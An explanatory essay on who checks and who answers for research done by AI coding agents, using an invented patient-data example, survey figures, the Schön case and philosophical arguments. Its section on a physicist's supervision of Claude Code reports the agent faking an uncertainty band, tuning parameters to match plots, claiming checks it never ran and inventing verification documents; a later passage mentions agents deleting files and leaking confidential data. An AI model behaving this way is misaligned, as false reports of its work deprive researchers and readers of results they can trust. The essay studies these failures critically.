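# Who checks, and who answers for, research done by AI coding agents

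## Research done by coding agents, and the questions its errors raise

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code, edits files and uses other software tools over many steps, with little human input between them. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, an introduction to such agents for social scientists, gives Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules and Antigravity as examples. Researchers use them to clean data, run statistical analyses and draw figures, and some let them draft the paper as well. Agents make programming mistakes, as people do, and some produce a result that looks correct. Someone has to find these mistakes, explain them to anyone who asks, and correct them, but it is often unclear who should do so when a project involves a student, a supervisor, several co-authors, a journal and a piece of commercial software.

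### What an agent does in a research project

A researcher using a chatbot asks for code, pastes it into a file, runs it and goes back with the error message. An agent does these steps itself. Ben Dichter, who runs a neuroscience software consultancy, describes in The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?* how the tools went from chat to autocompletion, and then to agents that write, test and debug code across many files. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents take on larger tasks and work more autonomously than earlier tools, with developers handing over whole jobs such as finding and fixing a bug. In research the job can be larger still. According to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), an agent can start from an idea and a dataset, write and run an analysis, interpret the output and revise the analysis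 on its own.

A session is one continuous run of an agent. A new session usually begins without memory of earlier ones, so the agent has only the files and instructions available to it. The transcript is the full record of a session: the instructions, the agent's replies, the commands it ran and their output.

### From a question to a published claim

In an invented example, a doctoral student wants to know how many heart-failure patients return to hospital within 30 days of going home, and whether the rate differs with age. She has two tables. The hospital's discharge table has one row for each of 1,000 patients and a column showing whether the patient came back. A register from the local clinics has their ages.

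She writes a specification, which is the written statement of what the code should do: match the tables by patient number, keep every discharged patient, and compute the share who returned, overall and by age group. The agent writes a few hundred lines of Python. One of them joins the tables:

```
merged = discharges.merge(register, on="patient_id")
```

In pandas, the usual Python library for tables, this command performs an "inner join" by default, which keeps a patient only if the same number appears in both tables. One clinic writes its numbers with leading zeros, so its patient "00417" is "417" in the hospital's table. The program finds no match for any of that clinic's 120 patients and drops them all. It shows no error message, because an inner join is supposed to discard unmatched rows.

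That clinic treats the sickest patients, and 60 of its 120 came back. In the full table, 200 of 1,000 patients returned, or 20 percent. In the joined table, 140 of 880 did, or 15.9 percent. The agent draws a bar chart by age group, the student puts it in her draft, and the paper reports that 16 percent of patients return within a month.

This is a silent error, a mistake that lets the program run normally and give a plausible but wrong result. A Harvard Physics resource page repeats a similar warning from a social scientist's work diary about agents that drop rows with missing values without mentioning it. If the agent had also ended its session with a message that it had matched and checked all patients, that would be overselling, a claim that work is finished, checked or certain when it is not.

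A person could have caught the loss at several points. The student looked at the question and the specification, since she wrote them, but perhaps nobody looked at the line with the join. The run ended normally, and the figure 880 may have scrolled past among other output. The chart doesn't show that patients are missing. In the paper, a co-author who remembers 1,000 patients might stop at "n = 880", but a journal reviewer who never saw the discharge table has no reason to. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe research as a chain in which experiments become claims and claims become manuscripts, and warn that an early error can grow on the way. Here, a fault in one line of code has become a statement about patients.

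Researchers' accounts of their own habits do not suggest that the student would have found the error. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts in which a researcher described one task and how they judged the AI's output. Data handling, which includes joins, was among the five most common tasks. In 52.8 percent of the accounts the researcher ran the code, which would not have revealed the student's error. Only 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported.

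Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, report more checking among people who work with open-source quantum software. Of their 621 respondents, 79 percent said they review AI-generated code by hand, 60 percent said they use automated tests or similar checks, and 5 percent said they do not check at all. Much of the difference from O'Brien and colleagues' results probably comes from how the questions were asked. Li and colleagues' respondents chose from a list of methods, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' respondents described in their own words what they had done on one occasion, and may have left things out. O'Brien and colleagues' accounts seem the closer guide to a single analysis like the student's, although they date from mid-2025, come mostly from American universities and mostly concern chat tools.

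### How many researchers use agents

Anthropic's survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March provides the most direct figures for 2026. Eighty-one percent had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists and 6 percent among public health researchers.

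The sample was not representative. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, recruited people for a study that offered them Claude accounts, which probably attracted people curious about Claude. But the question also undercounted users, because it covered only agents that run in a command line and missed people who use them solely through a desktop app. The survey is also old by the standards of this subject. Mackenzie reported in *Early verdicts on Claude Science* that Anthropic announced Claude Science, a workbench for scientists, on June 30, and Axios reported in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) that non-developers had become the fastest-growing group of Codex users. Among the kind of researcher Anthropic surveyed, the share is probably above twenty percent by now.

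Counts of the traces agents leave in public code are far lower. Claude Code by default signs the changes it makes ("commits") as a co-author. Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, searched for that signature among 15,933 scientists with public GitHub accounts and found it for 331 of them, or 2.1 percent. Economists and social scientists had the highest rates, but these reached only 3.4 percent, less than a tenth of the rate economists reported to Anthropic. The method misses private code, other agents and anyone who switches the signature off. Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, found agent commits in just 58 of 18,247 science repositories (0.32 percent). In the 15 repositories where Mockus could date the first agent commit, it was made no later than April 2025, so the count mostly describes an earlier period. In a wider census that Mockus cites,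 searching for an agent's own account name found only 3.3 percent of the Claude Code commits found by four methods combined.

Li and colleagues' data show the same mismatch for AI tools in general. Of 917 respondents, 715 said that they use AI for quantum tasks, but in the median quantum project, contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43 percent of the changes they proposed in 2026. Trace counts therefore give only loose lower bounds on use. Broader surveys do not show how common coding agents are in research either. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (Springer Nature, 2026) reports that nearly half of 10,480 researchers often use AI, but for finding information and editing text.

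In Anthropic's data, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents weekly, and the rate among tenured professors was less than half of that. This gap matters more for supervision than the overall rate, because the person who runs the agent is often junior and the senior author who signs the paper may never have used one.

### Verification, validation, review and reproduction

"Checking" covers several kinds of work, and the lost patients come to light in some of them and not in others.

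Verification means checking that the code and results match the specification and the reported method. In the example, the student can do this in a minute by counting the rows before and after the join, which gives 1,000 and 880. The count shows an error only because she wrote "keep every discharged patient". If she had written "merge the two tables", the inner join would arguably have met the specification, and the fault would lie in her instruction. She could also use an oracle test, which compares a program's output with reference values there is good reason to trust. For example, she might invent ten patients, some with leading zeros in their IDs, work out their return rate by hand and check whether the program gets the same number.

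Validation means checking that the method answers the scientific question. Even if the join were perfect, a low return rate might reflect deaths rather than good care, because a patient who dies at home in the second week can't return to hospital. Finding that problem requires someone who knows the disease, since no test of the code will reveal it. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, uses "verify" and "validate" more or less interchangeably, as many researchers do. The difference matters when people divide the work, because a cardiologist who can validate the measure may be unable to verify the Python code, and a programmer may have the opposite problem.

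Review means that someone other than the producer reads and judges the work. It can serve verification or validation, depending on what the reviewer reads. A colleague who reads the script may see the join, but a journal reviewer who has only the manuscript will not.

Reproduction means getting the reported result again from the same data and method, either by re-running the code or by writing it anew. Anyone who re-runs the student's script will get 15.9 percent every time, so the reproduction will succeed without revealing the error. A colleague who writes new code from the specification should get 20 percent, unless they make the same mistake with the default join. The difference between the two results would lead both of them to look for the cause.

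People who say they tested code may mean only that they ran it. O'Brien and colleagues counted phrases such as "I tested the suggestion" as only running the code, because they judged that respondents usually meant this. A supervisor who hears that a student has tested an analysis should ask what the student did.

### Who checks, who answers and who repairs

A year after publication, an analyst at the hospital writes to the authors. Her records show 1,000 patients, but the paper has 880, and the hospital has planned its beds around the paper's figure of 16 percent. The error involves three separate responsibilities that discussions of AI in research often conflate. Someone should have counted the rows before submission, someone has to reply to the analyst, and someone has to rerun the analysis, correct the paper and tell the hospital that its plan is based on a wrong number.

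The student may be the right person to do the counting, and her supervisor may be better placed to reply. Some papers also name a guarantor, an author who answers for the whole paper. All of them may need to help fix the error, along with the journal.

Published statements about AI use tend to cover who is responsible for the work better than who checked it. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, the authors write that GitHub Copilot produced the code behind every quantitative result and figure in two sections, and that they take full responsibility for the work. Their statement does not identify who read or tested the code. In *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), agents drafted the records of papers and software on which the study is based. The human authors likewise keep responsibility for what the agents drafted,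 but they also explain how it was checked. Each record includes a pointer to evidence that a reader can look up, and a later pass compared the records with the original material and reported contradictions.

Accountability is the duty to explain the work when asked, correct its errors and bear the consequences. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

- **Causing the error.** The agent wrote the join, the clinic added the zeros, and the student did not count. All three contributed, but the clinic owes the paper's readers no explanation, and the agent's session ended a year ago.
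- **Blame.** To blame someone is to judge that they fell short of what others could fairly expect. If the student had counted the rows and a much subtler fault had slipped through, she might deserve no blame at all. She and her co-authors would still have to explain and correct it.
- **Legal liability.** A court, a contract or a statute decides whether anyone owes compensation or faces a penalty. Most corrections of papers never get near that, and an employer can be liable for a mistake that it took no part in making.

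Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, hold that a computer system cannot bear responsibility, so culpability and moral accountability stay with people. Following the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, they see this as useful in practice, because a person who will have to answer for a result has a reason to make sure it is right. But they add that only people who are able to check the work can bear responsibility for it. This makes more sense as a condition on signing, so that a supervisor who cannot check the code has to find someone who can before her name goes on the paper. If it instead excused a supervisor who cannot read Python, the hospital's analyst would have nobody to write to. Dichter goes further and wants every line of code in a project, whoever or whatever wrote it, to have a specific person who can defend its logic and explain it to reviewers.

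### Quick to write, slow to check

Joins dropped patients from datasets long before coding agents existed, and scientists have always written much of their own code with little formal testing. Agents have changed the balance between writing and checking. Barnes observes that an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while the researcher may then need days or weeks to become convinced that the code is right. Kong and colleagues cite an automated system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours, which is faster than most people could read them, let alone check them.

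Writing code slowly by hand also involved some checking. A student who wrote the join by hand would have opened both tables to see what the patient numbers looked like, and might well have noticed the zeros. As Barnes puts it, scientists could once rely on their own coding skill as a reason to trust a result. They lose that reason when an agent writes the code. Unless someone decides to read it, a line of code can go from the agent to the journal without any human having seen it.

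Agents can also invalidate a check that was already done. Barnes describes a project where Step 2 creates a data file that Step 8 uses. An agent later changes the Step 2 script without telling the researcher, so the Step 8 result is out of date. The same thing could happen to the student. She counts the rows on Monday and finds all 1,000. On Thursday, in a new session, she asks for different age groups, and the agent rewrites the script that loads the tables, so her earlier count no longer shows that every row is loaded.

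She can automate the count with a line that stops the program unless the joined table has exactly 1,000 rows. Lotz and Wenzel expect the largest savings from agents in tasks like this, where people can state the expected behaviour in advance and test it automatically. Somebody still has to think of the test and know that the table should have 1,000 rows.

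## What academic supervision relies on, and what an agent lacks

The heart-failure student's supervisor would probably not have counted the rows either. Most supervisors of computational work read drafts, look at figures, ask questions, and open the code when something looks odd.

Supervisors could work this way because they had other reasons to trust a student's result. They usually gave a beginner a problem whose answer they could judge. Students checked their own work before showing it and, ideally, admitted which parts they doubted. They had a reputation to lose, and they eventually had to explain the result to an examiner or a sceptical co-author. They also worked slowly enough for a weekly meeting to catch a wrong turn before much depended on it. None of this guaranteed a correct result, but it let a professor with six students put her name on work she had no time to repeat.

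### Why one scientist has to rely on another

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave an account of this arrangement that philosophers still debate. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to believe that A does. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally believe the claim, even if B could not follow the evidence. B's reasons are about A, for instance that A is competent and did the necessary work. They add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of such beliefs has to end with someone who has the evidence.

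Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that counted. Hardwig notes that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. He concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows it and no single member does. Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites Hardwig's 1991 paper on the same subject for the point that gathering and analysing evidence often takes too long, or costs too much, for one scientist alone.

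In the hospital example, the supervisor believes the 16 percent figure because she thinks the student has good reasons for it. The student believes it because the agent's program ran and gave that number. If nobody read the join or counted the rows, neither of them has seen the evidence. The supervisor's belief may still be reasonable, since the student has always been careful, and Hardwig grants that such a belief can be false. But besides knowing that the student is careful, the supervisor now has to know whether the student has seen the evidence herself.

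Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, objects that Hardwig and others fail to distinguish trusting someone from relying on them. Trusting a colleague's report means acting on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on the colleague means assuming only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager, for example, relies on a hitter who misses more often than not. Someone who merely relies on a report treats it as possibly right and asks again when they can. Machery quotes a senior scientist whose postdoc had invented data. She had stopped reviewing his originals after the first exciting results.

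Reliance in this sense suits agents better than trust does, because a supervisor can use an agent's code without believing the agent's account of it. Machery adds that reliance is justified only if there are real signs of competence and good intentions. A research group can measure an agent's competence on similar tasks, but the idea of good intentions is harder to apply to software. An agent's confident closing message is poor evidence of competence or good intentions.

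### What the Schön inquiry asked of co-authors

In 2002 Bell Labs, an American industrial laboratory, asked five scientists led by Malcolm Beasley to investigate the work of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist whose papers reported a remarkable series of breakthroughs in electronics. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Schön had used the same curves to represent different materials and plotted mathematical functions as if they were measurements.

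Others supplied starting materials, but Schön did nearly all the fabrication, measurement and data processing alone. No co-author had witnessed any of the most significant results. He had kept no systematic laboratory records, and no working device was left to test. He had also deleted almost all the raw data, reportedly because his computer didn't have enough memory.

The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct and found no evidence that their laboratory practices fell outside what their fields accepted. It then asked separately whether they had shown "professional responsibility", since by signing the papers they had implicitly endorsed them. It found no widely accepted standard for this, so it adopted a minimal one of its own, which balances the trust that collaboration needs against each researcher's responsibility for results published under their name. It did not endorse the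 view that each co-author answers for the whole paper, because co-authors differ in expertise, seniority and involvement. The committee concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities under its minimal standard, though in one case it felt unqualified to decide.

The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funder, already had a stricter rule, which held that authors are always jointly responsible for a paper's content. Brinkman, writing in the American Physical Society's newspaper that November, agreed with the committee that this is unworkable, since a co-author may only have supplied the crystals. CBS News quoted Beasley as saying that the scientific community had not thought the issue through.

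Schön committed misconduct, whereas a dropped clinic is an ordinary accident. But his co-authors were in much the same position as someone who signs a paper that an agent largely produced. One producer had done the work, nobody else had watched, and the results looked good. The co-authors followed the accepted practice of their fields, and the false results were still published. That practice was evidently too weak for work done by a single unobserved producer.

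According to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*, Bell Labs managers knew of some problems in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. A supervisor could make the same mistake with an agent by fixing one skipped step without checking whether the agent had skipped others.

### A physicist supervises an agent

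Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Code, an AI agent running the model Claude Opus 4.5, as he would a graduate student. He described the result in *Vibe Physics* (2026), an essay on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. The essay urges readers to buy a subscription, so its praise deserves some skepticism. The failures he lists are more credible, because neither he nor Anthropic had an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

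In Schwartz's department, second-year theory students get well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier studies, in which the supervisor can check each step. He picked one of these. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris from an electron-positron collision. At one point in the distribution of that number, the "Sudakov shoulder", the standard approximations give nonsense. The project was to correct the prediction there by resummation, which adds up the troublesome terms at every order of the approximation instead of stopping after the first few.

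He had first asked each of the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and all of them failed. For the experiment, he allowed himself to give Claude Code only text instructions. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if those models had also worked only from text prompts.

Claude, GPT and Gemini each drafted a plan, and he had them merge the drafts into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude kept notes on every task and a summary of every stage so that it could look up earlier results. The first pass took about two and a half hours and needed supervision. After finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, Claude reported that it was ready for the second. By the end of the third day, it had produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

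The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. He says Claude also faked the uncertainty band in one figure. He had asked for a band that combined three standard kinds of variation, but Claude dropped one as too large and then altered the curve to make it smoother.

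Claude made its most serious mistake at the start of the derivation, where it copied a factorization formula from a different physical system without adapting it. A factorization formula splits a calculation into parts that a physicist can work out separately, and every later result in the paper depended on this one. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz, who has written a textbook on quantum field theory, did not notice the mistake at first. He then needed hours to confirm where it was. Claude corrected it after one short instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles.

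Claude's reports of its own checking were unreliable too. It wrote "verified" when it had not checked. When he asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known results, it produced verification documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It tended to stop after finding one error, so he repeated the request until it found nothing new. He also had to name the field's standard checks because Claude did not identify them itself, and each one exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Once he named a check, Claude did it in about five minutes, whereas he thinks a student who had to learn it might take two weeks.

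He also had Claude write out every calculation in full for GPT and Gemini to check. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. When all three agreed, the result was usually right, but in a few places they had all missed the same terms.

*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) came out on January 5 after more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. Nobody timed the alternatives, and this is only one problem, which he chose because he was confident that he could solve it himself. Claude Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but a supervisor still wouldn't know which results were wrong.

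In the acknowledgements, Schwartz credits Claude with all the calculations and takes full responsibility for the content. He remarks that graduate students often share implicit responsibility for papers they cannot fully understand, so everyone knows that an error is really the fault of the principal investigator (PI) who leads the project. Schwartz could accept that responsibility with some confidence because he had checked every step. A PI who could not have recognised the wrong formula would not know how much risk they were accepting.

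### Which norms work for an agent

Choosing a problem whose answer the supervisor can judge works with an agent much as it does with a student. It probably contributed more than anything else to Schwartz's success, since he knew which terms looked odd and which checks to ask for. But a research group can easily lose this ability to judge the answer without noticing, because an agent will produce code for a method that nobody in the group knows. A student would have needed months to learn the method, but the group would then have had someone who understood it. Before the work starts, a supervisor in this position can find a colleague who knows the method or have the agent solve a case with a known answer.

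A student's checks and admitted doubts are much harder to carry over to agents. A student who says "I'm not sure about the clinic data" has told the supervisor where to look. Even a plain "I checked it" is useful if students say it more often about correct work than about wrong work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of results are correct, and that a student reports having checked 90 percent of the correct ones but only 30 percent of the wrong ones. After that report, the supervisor can raise her estimate that a result is correct from 80 to about 92 percent. If an agent always reports a check, whether or not it did one, her estimate stays at 80 percent.

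She can ask for the check's output rather than a statement that it was done. In the hospital example, this would be the two row counts and the command that printed them. Since Claude produced verification documents with invented content, a person should rerun the important checks. Schwartz also gave the agent standing instructions to show each calculation or else write that it did not know, but these helped only a little.

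Other scientists also want to see more than the final answer. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 builds research agents itself. It recruited the interviewees from its existing network, so their answers show which concerns exist but not how common they are. Ai2 groups these concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. According to Ai2, researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed. A supervisor would seldom have had to ask a student what information they had accessed.

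Reputation gives students a reason to be careful, because careless work may later hurt their references and job prospects. An agent has no career, and its next session usually starts without any record of its mistakes. Reputation also helps supervisors decide how closely to check, since a student who has done three careful projects has given them reason to check the fourth lightly. An agent's good record is weaker evidence, because it may not extend to other kinds of task and the vendor can change the model under the same product name.

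The nearest substitute for a reputation is something like the batting averages in Machery's example, a log the group keeps of how often an agent's work on similar tasks failed a check. The person who runs the agent still has a reputation to protect, if everyone knows who that person is. But a good reputation can also mislead. Beasley and colleagues wrote that Schön, who fabricated data, was by all accounts hard-working and productive.

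By default, work with an agent lacks the slow pace and regular meetings of academic supervision, but a supervisor can bring much of that back. Schwartz observes that no graduate student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. With a weekly meeting, he would have first seen the work after all 20 pages were written, but he had built in stops well before then. When the agent crashed in the middle of a task during the second stage, he restarted it and told it to do one task at a time, write a summary and wait for him to read it. The hospital student could add similar stops after loading the data, before computing the main result and before drafting any text. The stops take up some of the time the agent saves, and they are easy to neglect. Schwartz now usually has four or five projects running at once and moves between windows, checking output and sending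 the next prompt.

A student's good answer to an unexpected question is good evidence that the student understands the work, because such answers are hard to improvise. An agent will answer any question at once, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it matches what the program does. Claude, for example, gave plausible justifications for results that it had not derived. The duty to explain a result therefore has to fall to a person, who in any case is the only one who can be accountable for it. At the meeting, the student can explain the agent's code with the agent switched off, while the supervisor picks the lines. This also shows whether Hardwig's chain ends with someone who has the evidence. Somebody should be able to pass this test for each important number, but not every author needs to, and the 99 physicists could not have passed it for their whole paper.

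Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), two British university leaders, write in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* that doctoral supervision is becoming a three-way partnership of student, supervisor and AI. They argue that this makes good supervision more important than ever. Their article is an opinion piece, but the comparison of norms supports their argument, because most of the substitutes need extra work from a person, often the student, who has the least practice at it.

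### What students may not learn

People learn to check analyses partly by doing the work that agents now take over. Schwartz found that Claude was best at running fits and statistical analyses and at suggesting ways to test the agreement between theory and simulation. He calls this grunt work one of the main ways graduate students learn, and says he was relieved to hand it over. Unlike a second-year student, though, he had already learned from it. In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, Natelson (2026) replies that university research also exists to educate people, and doubts that the field can stop training experts yet.

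Students also learn from their mistakes. A doctoral student revising a paper for a journal might find that a stale line in an old data-cleaning script produced her significant result. She already knew the correct syntax, but she learns to keep raw and cleaned data apart, to run the whole analysis from one pipeline and to be suspicious of results she likes. An agent that catches the line early prevents a false result from being published, which is surely worthwhile, but she may then take years to pick up those habits.

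Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

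InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quiz gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Anyone checking an agent's code particularly needs debugging skills.

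The experiment measured what people remembered straight after a short task with one unfamiliar library, so it does not show whether the gap lasts or what happens over a doctorate. The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users no longer spend time working out what to ask. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

Some scientists Ai2 interviewed share the worry. One asked whether a correct result is enough if the researcher learned nothing. Interviewees were divided between excitement about faster progress and what Ai2 calls existential concern about the role of human scientists.

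### What students can gain

Students also lose time to obstacles that teach them little. In the last of Shen and Tamkin's four pilot studies, 90 percent of the people with AI finished both tasks, compared with 60 percent of those without. Several of those without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study. But the pilot group with AI also did much worse on the quiz, so removing such obstacles did not by itself produce learning.

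Within the main study's AI group, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it do all the coding averaged 39 percent, and four who kept asking it to debug or verify their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the stronger learners may have asked better questions. Still, the results fit Anthropic's summary, which links stronger mastery to using AI to build comprehension as well as to produce code.

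Agents may also help a student enter a new field. In a comment on Natelson's post, an anonymous physicist says they hold a tenure-track position, have worked in several fields, and took over a decade to make solid connections between them. They think AI could have shortened this considerably by helping them find the substantial questions sooner. This is one person's guess about their own past, made with ten years of experience in judging the answers. Some of the scientists in Ai2's interviews hoped to save time on routine work and spend it on fieldwork, new ideas or mentoring. Students would benefit if supervisors spent it on mentoring.

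One of them, an early-career biologist, limits their AI use while learning the skills they hope to teach later. A supervisor could plan a project the same way. The heart-failure student might write the first join herself, open both tables to see why 120 patients disappear, and only then let the agent produce the analysis by age group.

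## Deciding who answers for the work

When the hospital's analyst writes that 120 patients are missing from the paper, the agent that dropped them will not reply, but the student, her supervisor, their co-authors, the university, the journal or the company that sells the agent could. Guidance for scientists usually holds the researcher who used the tool responsible. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, hold the scientist responsible even when AI wrote part of the code behind a published result. They regard AI tools as instruments whose output the user has to validate. "AI wrote it" is no defence, and disclosing the use of AI doesn't reduce the responsibility. They also expect the scientist to understand the code well enough to defend the method, explain its limits and track down the cause of a strange result.

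### The standard argument

Few authors spell out the reasoning behind this answer. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To answer for a result, a party must be able to explain it, face consequences for careless work and repair the damage if the result is wrong.
2. An agent cannot do all of this.
3. The person who chose to use the agent and signed the result can.
4. So that person answers for it.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that somebody has to answer for the work. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) make this assumption openly in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, where they call it morally indefensible to hold nobody responsible when an agent fabricates data or copies text.

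On their account, a party is morally responsible for an act if it caused the act, is the kind of being that can have duties, and had a duty that applied. For example, if a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but the parent, who should have been watching, is morally responsible for it. A researcher who uses an AI agent is in the parent's position, with the agent in the child's. If anything, the researcher has less room than the parent to plead bad luck, because the researcher chose the agent for its ability to do the work.

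Resnik and colleagues derive three duties for human authors. Authors must oversee the agent, giving it clear direction and staying engaged throughout, as they would with a graduate student or postdoc who will make mistakes. They must disclose what the agent did, along with its name and version, prominently enough that readers will see it. They must also remain accountable after publication by answering questions from scientists and the public, sharing data and code, correcting the record and responding to allegations of misconduct.

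In the hospital project, counting the rows would have been part of oversight, and replying to the analyst is part of accountability. Disclosing that an agent wrote the analysis code would have given readers a reason to be careful, but it would not by itself have shown them the join.

### When no single person can do everything

In the argument, one party can explain the work, face consequences and make repairs. In a research group, these abilities often belong to different people. The student can explain the specification, the supervisor has the reputation to lose, and perhaps only a data manager has permission to rerun anything on patient records.

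In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" to describe how hard it is to say who is responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes a similar point about computer systems. People expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, but the more complex the system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible. With a coding agent, even more people contribute to the work, including everyone who trained the model and set its default behaviour.

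Thompson proposed judging each official by what they did and knew, rather than blaming the head of the office for everything or the group as a whole. A workshop of German physicists reached a similar position for science. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues, 2025) holds that a team shares accountability for its results while each member remains responsible for their own contribution.

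That works well for errors inside somebody's part. But the loss of the patients was not an error inside either part, because the clinic's register was correct and the student's specification was reasonable. Someone therefore has to make sure that the division of work leaves no gaps, and the guarantor is a good choice. The Schön committee declined to make every co-author answer for the whole paper, but asking this of one person is far less demanding. The guarantor needs to know who can explain each line of code and be able to reach that person a year later, but need not be able to explain it all themselves.

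### What an agent can and cannot do

An agent can do some of what accountability requires. If the student asks why the joined table has only 880 rows, the agent may well find the inner join responsible and fix it in a minute. So the claim that agents cannot answer for research needs a better basis than an inability to explain or repair code.

Resnik and colleagues give moral agency as the reason. They hold that to act morally, a being has to understand its duty and be motivated from within to do it, and they see too little evidence that current agents can do either. They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers require less for moral agency.

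*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of a physicist who supervised an agent developing scientific software, gives a different reason. A parameter took the value 0.27, which made no physical sense. According to the study, a student would have grown uneasy and eventually asked whether the whole approach was wrong, but the agent could not. The study calls this missing ability "explanatory agency" and argues that authorship and responsibility should stay with the supervising human until agents have it. But the study compared the agent with an imagined student, and a later model might ask the right question.

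A more lasting reason is that an agent, however clever, has no career or money to lose, so nobody can impose a consequence on it that would matter to the hospital. Resnik and colleagues compare the agent to a faulty fuel pump, which a mechanic repairs or replaces but doesn't blame. They also consider whether the law might one day treat agents as persons, as it treats corporations. An agent with legal status and assets could at least pay compensation, but they reply that legal status would not settle the ethical question.

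### Answering for what one could not predict

The best-known objection concerns the human who signs. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines upset the usual practice of holding a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because neither can in principle predict how such a machine will behave. He concluded that it would be wrong to hold either of them morally responsible or legally liable. Society could either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

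The student studying heart failure could make this argument in her own defense. She asked the agent to keep every discharged patient, and she had no warning that its join would drop some of them.

But the student could have inspected the result even though she couldn't predict it. A self-driving car can make a wrong turn before anyone has time to object. A research result usually does no harm until someone publishes it or acts on it, so the student has until then to count the rows. This supports the rule that people should not publish what they cannot check. Resnik and colleagues go further and argue that doing research with AI without reviewing its output would be reckless, a term that also matters in misconduct law.

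Applied strictly, the rule would have stopped Hardwig's 99 physicists from publishing, since none of them could check the whole paper. It makes more sense when applied to a team, including any outsiders the team can ask for help. The rule also can't cover actions that take effect at once. Resnik and colleagues mention agents that deleted files and shared confidential information. If an agent deletes the only copy of the discharge table, checking its work before publication is too late. In that case, the researcher answers for earlier decisions about what the agent was permitted to do and whether to keep a backup.

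People can also take on duties for events they did not cause or foresee. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend stops paying, even though she spent none of it. Similarly, Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes authorship as less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair representation of its evidence. So even if Matthias's argument excuses the student from blame, she and her co-authors took on the duties of replying and correcting when they put their names to the paper.

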